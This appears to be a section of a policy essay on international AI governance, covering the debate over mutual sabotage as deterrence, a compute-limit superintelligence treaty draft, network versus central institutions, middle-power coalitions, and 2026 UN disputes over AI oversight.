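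Defending an AI project would be much harder than sabotaging it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Employees and hackers could still sabotage it. A government that expects this has little reason to race for an AI monopoly.

This strategy is strong because it does not rely on a rival's promises. Each state enforces the limit itself, so the threat could remain credible after a change of government. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt unrealistic because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and states would break a treaty with no force behind it.

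Past cases show that sabotage is possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and in none of these cases did one nuclear power attack another's most valued project.

Critics object that the threat has no clear trigger. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. AI improves gradually, and a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one running a shopping service. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should agree on which projects are destabilizing, tell each other how they would respond, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless site.

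MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that using force to stop AI development also assumes there is some stage of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before it is too late. This is more plausible while training requires enormous data centres. If small, hidden ones became enough, rivals would have no visible site to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day check a site and report only whether it complied, but the host would have to consent.

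Another objection is that AI may not produce such a sudden advantage. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in predictions that AI will transform deterrence, and gives *Superintelligence Strategy* as an example. If leaders agree with her, they will not risk a war to stop a training run, so the threat to do so would be weak, although the danger would also be smaller.

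The most serious worry is that sabotage could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing incentives that states already have, not calling for attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also expect capable states to make such threats, and want stabilizing measures to manage them. This is a fair reply to the charge of warmongering, but the plan still has a problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends cyberattacks that leave few traces, since training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, yet it also calls for each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. A state will not be deterred by sabotage that it takes for a software fault. If its engineers take a real fault for sabotage, the government may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

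Deterrence therefore needs much of the cooperation it might seem to replace. States must agree on red lines, and they need a channel for asking each other about suspicious failures. Hendrycks and colleagues also want formal agreements not to fortify large data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The threat of sabotage could make such agreements easier to enforce, but rival governments would still have to negotiate them.

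### When enemies have cooperated before

The Cold War agreements described in earlier sections had several conditions in common, though none of the agreements needed all of them.

| Condition | Cold War example | United States and China in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments had felt the danger | The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis | Partly: both acknowledge some risks, but neither has had a comparable scare |
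| Neither expected to win the race outright | The 1972 limit on missile defences | No: Washington wants to keep its lead and China expects to catch up |
| Each wanted the same rule for its own reasons | Both navies wanted to sail freely | Yes for incident warnings and control of nuclear launches; no for limits on development |
| States could detect cheating at a tolerable cost in secrecy | Satellites could count missile silos | Partly for large data centres; hardly at all for military software |
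| Officials had a reason to protect the arrangement | Annual meetings between the navies | Not yet: the officials in charge also manage the trade dispute |

These conditions favour modest agreements on warnings and nuclear control over any limit on how fast AI develops. The second condition could change if China catches up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely closed the gap in long-range missiles. An American government that no longer expected to stay ahead might find shared limits on AI more attractive. But the lack of limits could also be most dangerous at that point, because a close race gives both sides the strongest reasons to cut corners on safety.

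## Is a network of bodies better than one central institution?

A network works well for warnings, research and partial agreements, because states can start on these without first deciding who is in charge. Enforcing a limit on AI development would probably require a central body, but only the United States and China could give it enough power, and neither has offered to. Small coalitions can act without waiting for them, but their agreements do not bind the states that build the strongest AI.

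### The case for a network

Keohane and Victor described climate policy as a regime complex and compared it with the best single regime that governments might accept, not an ideal one. Governments differed widely in how much they cared about the climate and what they could do about it. Separate bodies let willing governments go further on part of the problem and change the rules as they learned more. Keohane and Victor attached conditions, including that the rules be compatible and the bodies accountable.

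The Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that widening access to AI and regulating its military use are different jobs, so different bodies can do them, each with members suited to the task. These bodies can also start without a treaty, and Carnegie thought a treaty "will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term".

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) take the internet as their model for AI governance. No central body runs the internet, and if one route fails, messages take another. They want a "network of networks" with the same spare capacity, and call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited". They argue that if two bodies do the same work, governments can see which does it better. They acknowledge that the internet also spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security later.

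Backup routes help only if they can fail separately. Suppose a warning about a stray AI agent can travel by a direct line between governments, a UN contact list or a group of technical institutes, and each route delivers it in time in 70% of cases. If their failures are independent, all three fail in only about 3% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if all three depend on the company first telling its own government, and companies do that promptly only half the time, the warning arrives in time in less than half of cases. Adding a fourth route would hardly change this. In the Australian health portal breach, the company caused most of the delay.

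Kerry and colleagues also cite Metcalfe's Law, under which a network's value grows with the square of the number of its connection points. The work of coordinating the network can grow the same way. Ten institutions form 45 pairs whose rules might conflict, and twenty form 190.

### The case for a central body

In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared fragmented and centralised governance using the history of other international regimes. They argued that a central body could have more political weight, work more efficiently and discourage states from taking a dispute to whichever forum suits them. But it could be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They concluded that locking in a badly designed body could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

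The usual model for a central institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman and two other cofounders of OpenAI proposed a counterpart for superintelligence in 2023, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Kerry and colleagues point out that AI, unlike nuclear energy, has uses throughout the economy. An AI agency with similar powers would therefore have far more to inspect.

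Scher and colleagues designed a much stronger body for their draft treaty of November 2025, which would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could make it safe. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other states later, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and checks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². It would also restrict research into better training methods, because better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

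Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and nearly five years to reach the upper one. These limits are strict by today's standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

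Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want the treaty to cover every state. The coalition would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, impose sanctions on those that refused to join, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

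The treaty proposal keeps the council small so that its members could change the rules quickly, and because the United States and China hold most of the power. It acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist, and that the treaty would forgo some benefits of AI and give up the American lead. An appendix describes how states could build up to the full agreement in stages.

This treaty would reduce commitment problems more than anything in the present network, because it would check whether states kept their promises and punish many of those that didn't. Its weak point is the council, because no higher authority could stop the United States or China from cheating. If one of them cheated, the treaty would mainly help the other by giving it earlier and better evidence, and the other's main remedies would be to withdraw or retaliate.

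### Middle powers and the Manchester Compact

Middle powers have some bargaining strength. A Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, two of the three makers of the fast memory in AI chips are South Korean, and the European Union can set conditions for selling in its market. Carnegie notes that small coalitions can also move faster than bodies with more members.

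So far, though, they have mostly issued declarations. In September 2026 the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, endorsed a joint declaration at the UN calling for greater oversight of advanced AI models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). A coalition could do more by requiring companies that sell in its members' markets to report incidents there within a day. An American company would then have to warn those governments even if the US government opposed the rule.

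Britain wants to involve the great powers. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said in September that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

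The G20 is a promising place for this because the United States, China, Russia and India are all members. Its members also helped turn a promise between the United States and China on commercial cyber espionage into a wider norm. But the G20 works by consensus, and the independent checks will be particularly hard to agree on. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home.

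Wilkinson and colleagues also doubt that middle powers want strict rules, since many are counting on AI for economic growth. If the United States and China resist, Britain will have to choose between a weak compact that everyone signs and a stronger one without those two. The stronger one could still improve warnings among its members, but it would do little about a crisis between the two leading powers.

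### How the designs fare on real cases

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired answer. It has had both uses and limits in military AI. Because the talks in Geneva require consensus, supporters of rules on autonomous weapons also went to the General Assembly in New York, and the REAIM summits gave governments a third forum.

If Geneva had been the only forum, Russia could have used its veto there to stop discussion of the subject. But opponents can also favor the forum that suits them, and Russia has long argued that these talks belong in Geneva. Discussions in New York have kept up the pressure, though Russia still has its veto in Geneva.

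The same division of labour leaves gaps. The Geneva experts deal with weapons, REAIM with military uses and the UN's scientific panel with non-military ones. When an AI agent disrupts a hospital and nobody knows who sent it, officials cannot tell which category the case belongs in. A central body could take the case before anyone settled that question, but only if its founders let it. The governments that kept the UN's panel away from military AI would probably want to restrict a new agency in the same way.

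A network can leave out many countries. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none. The draft superintelligence treaty would bring nearly every country under its rules but initially give only two states a seat on the council. UN bodies admit every country, although poor ones may lack the money to take part.

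Chesterman worries more about the companies, because they decide what to build, how quickly and with which safeguards. In the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, governments committed to making their technology laws comply with human rights law but only called on companies to respect the same principles. An agency that only governments could join would have the same problem unless those governments made its rules binding on the companies.

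Neither the network nor the central institution has responded quickly. The Hugging Face intrusion began in mid-July 2026, and the UN Security Council met to discuss advanced AI ten weeks later, the same week the United States and China agreed on their incident channel. The IAEA's emergency centre relays warnings of nuclear accidents around the clock. An AI equivalent could be central without having power over any state, so governments could add it to the existing network.

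A network is weakest at enforcement, but an agency modelled on the IAEA would not solve that problem. The IAEA cannot punish states itself. In 2003 it reported North Korea to the Security Council, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them. An AI agency that relied on the Council could therefore enforce its rules against most countries, but not against the United States or China, which build the leading models.

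### The clash at the United Nations

France chaired the Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The invited experts made fairly modest requests. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman asked for common standards, rapid incident reports and secure channels for sharing threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states assess advanced AI for themselves (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global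 cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). A network could do most of this, but checking claims made by a company or a rival would require a right of access that no existing international body has.

Governments disagreed about who should govern AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. A UN resolution on military AI did little more than arrange three days of talks, but the United States had said in 2025 that it risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

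China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and called for a global governance system based on consensus. Consensus would let China block any rule it disliked, so the proposal would not place it under a higher authority. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls on AI, with any dialogue limited to governments and run by consensus, while France urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

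The United States objected to central authority, not to all cooperation. By the end of that week, Trump and Xi had agreed on the incident channel, which creates no body above either government.

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft supporting the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI. The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI but excluded military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian technology site CNews gives 42.

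Brazil, India and China voted for the draft. The United States said it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money to help poorer countries take part in the next session of the Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, blamed Western resistance on the draft's call to share technology and prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI.

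The vote count is a poor measure of support for the UN's role in AI. In February only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the scientific panel's members, so nearly all of the draft's 57 opponents let the panel go ahead. Russia's position also depends on the forum. It promotes the UN's role in civilian AI, where the draft is not binding, but resists strong rules on autonomous weapons. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

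### Does large change need a crisis?

Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA grew out of the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wilkinson and colleagues add more recent cases. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states agreed on nuclear safety norms. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks and a new international board for financial stability. After the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities.

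These examples make the link look stronger than it is, because they leave out crises that led to little. Even the IAEA did not open until 12 years after Hiroshima. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, while the shock was still fresh, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and say that crises often produce governance but do not reliably produce good governance.

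Chesterman cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as an exception in which states acted without a disaster. But climate change shows that broad scientific agreement may not be enough to make states act, and Chesterman sees no consensus on AI and even less willingness to coordinate.

The claim that preparation matters has better support. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others promptly of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The IAEA had issued guidelines on such notices the year before, so negotiators had a text to work from. The convention is a useful precedent for a duty to report AI incidents. But radiation detectors in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident before Moscow announced it, whereas a secret AI system that entered a foreign network might leave no clear sign of who sent it.

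Waiting for a crisis is particularly dangerous where AI could cause war. The financial crisis hurt many countries at once and no enemy had launched it, but an AI crisis between rivals may look like an attack. The injured government may then retaliate before anyone proposes a new institution. The July intrusion at Hugging Face was a mild warning, and neither leading power responded by accepting an authority above itself.

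Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaty texts that states could adopt quickly, with red lines agreed in advance. They also recommend giving technical institutes a formal role in crises, developing ways to shut down models or distribute fixes, opening private channels between diplomats and between experts, and getting more information from companies. They warn that countries that do none of this will have rules imposed on them by others, which gives middle powers a reason to start early.

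The draft superintelligence treaty could serve as one of these texts, though frightened governments might adopt only part of it, such as the rules for tracking chips. A notification agreement would be easier to prepare. Governments could decide now that if an AI system disrupts hospitals or power stations in two countries, their officials will meet within a day and the company responsible will hand over its records. These terms are easier to settle before an incident, when no government knows whether it will be requesting records or providing them.
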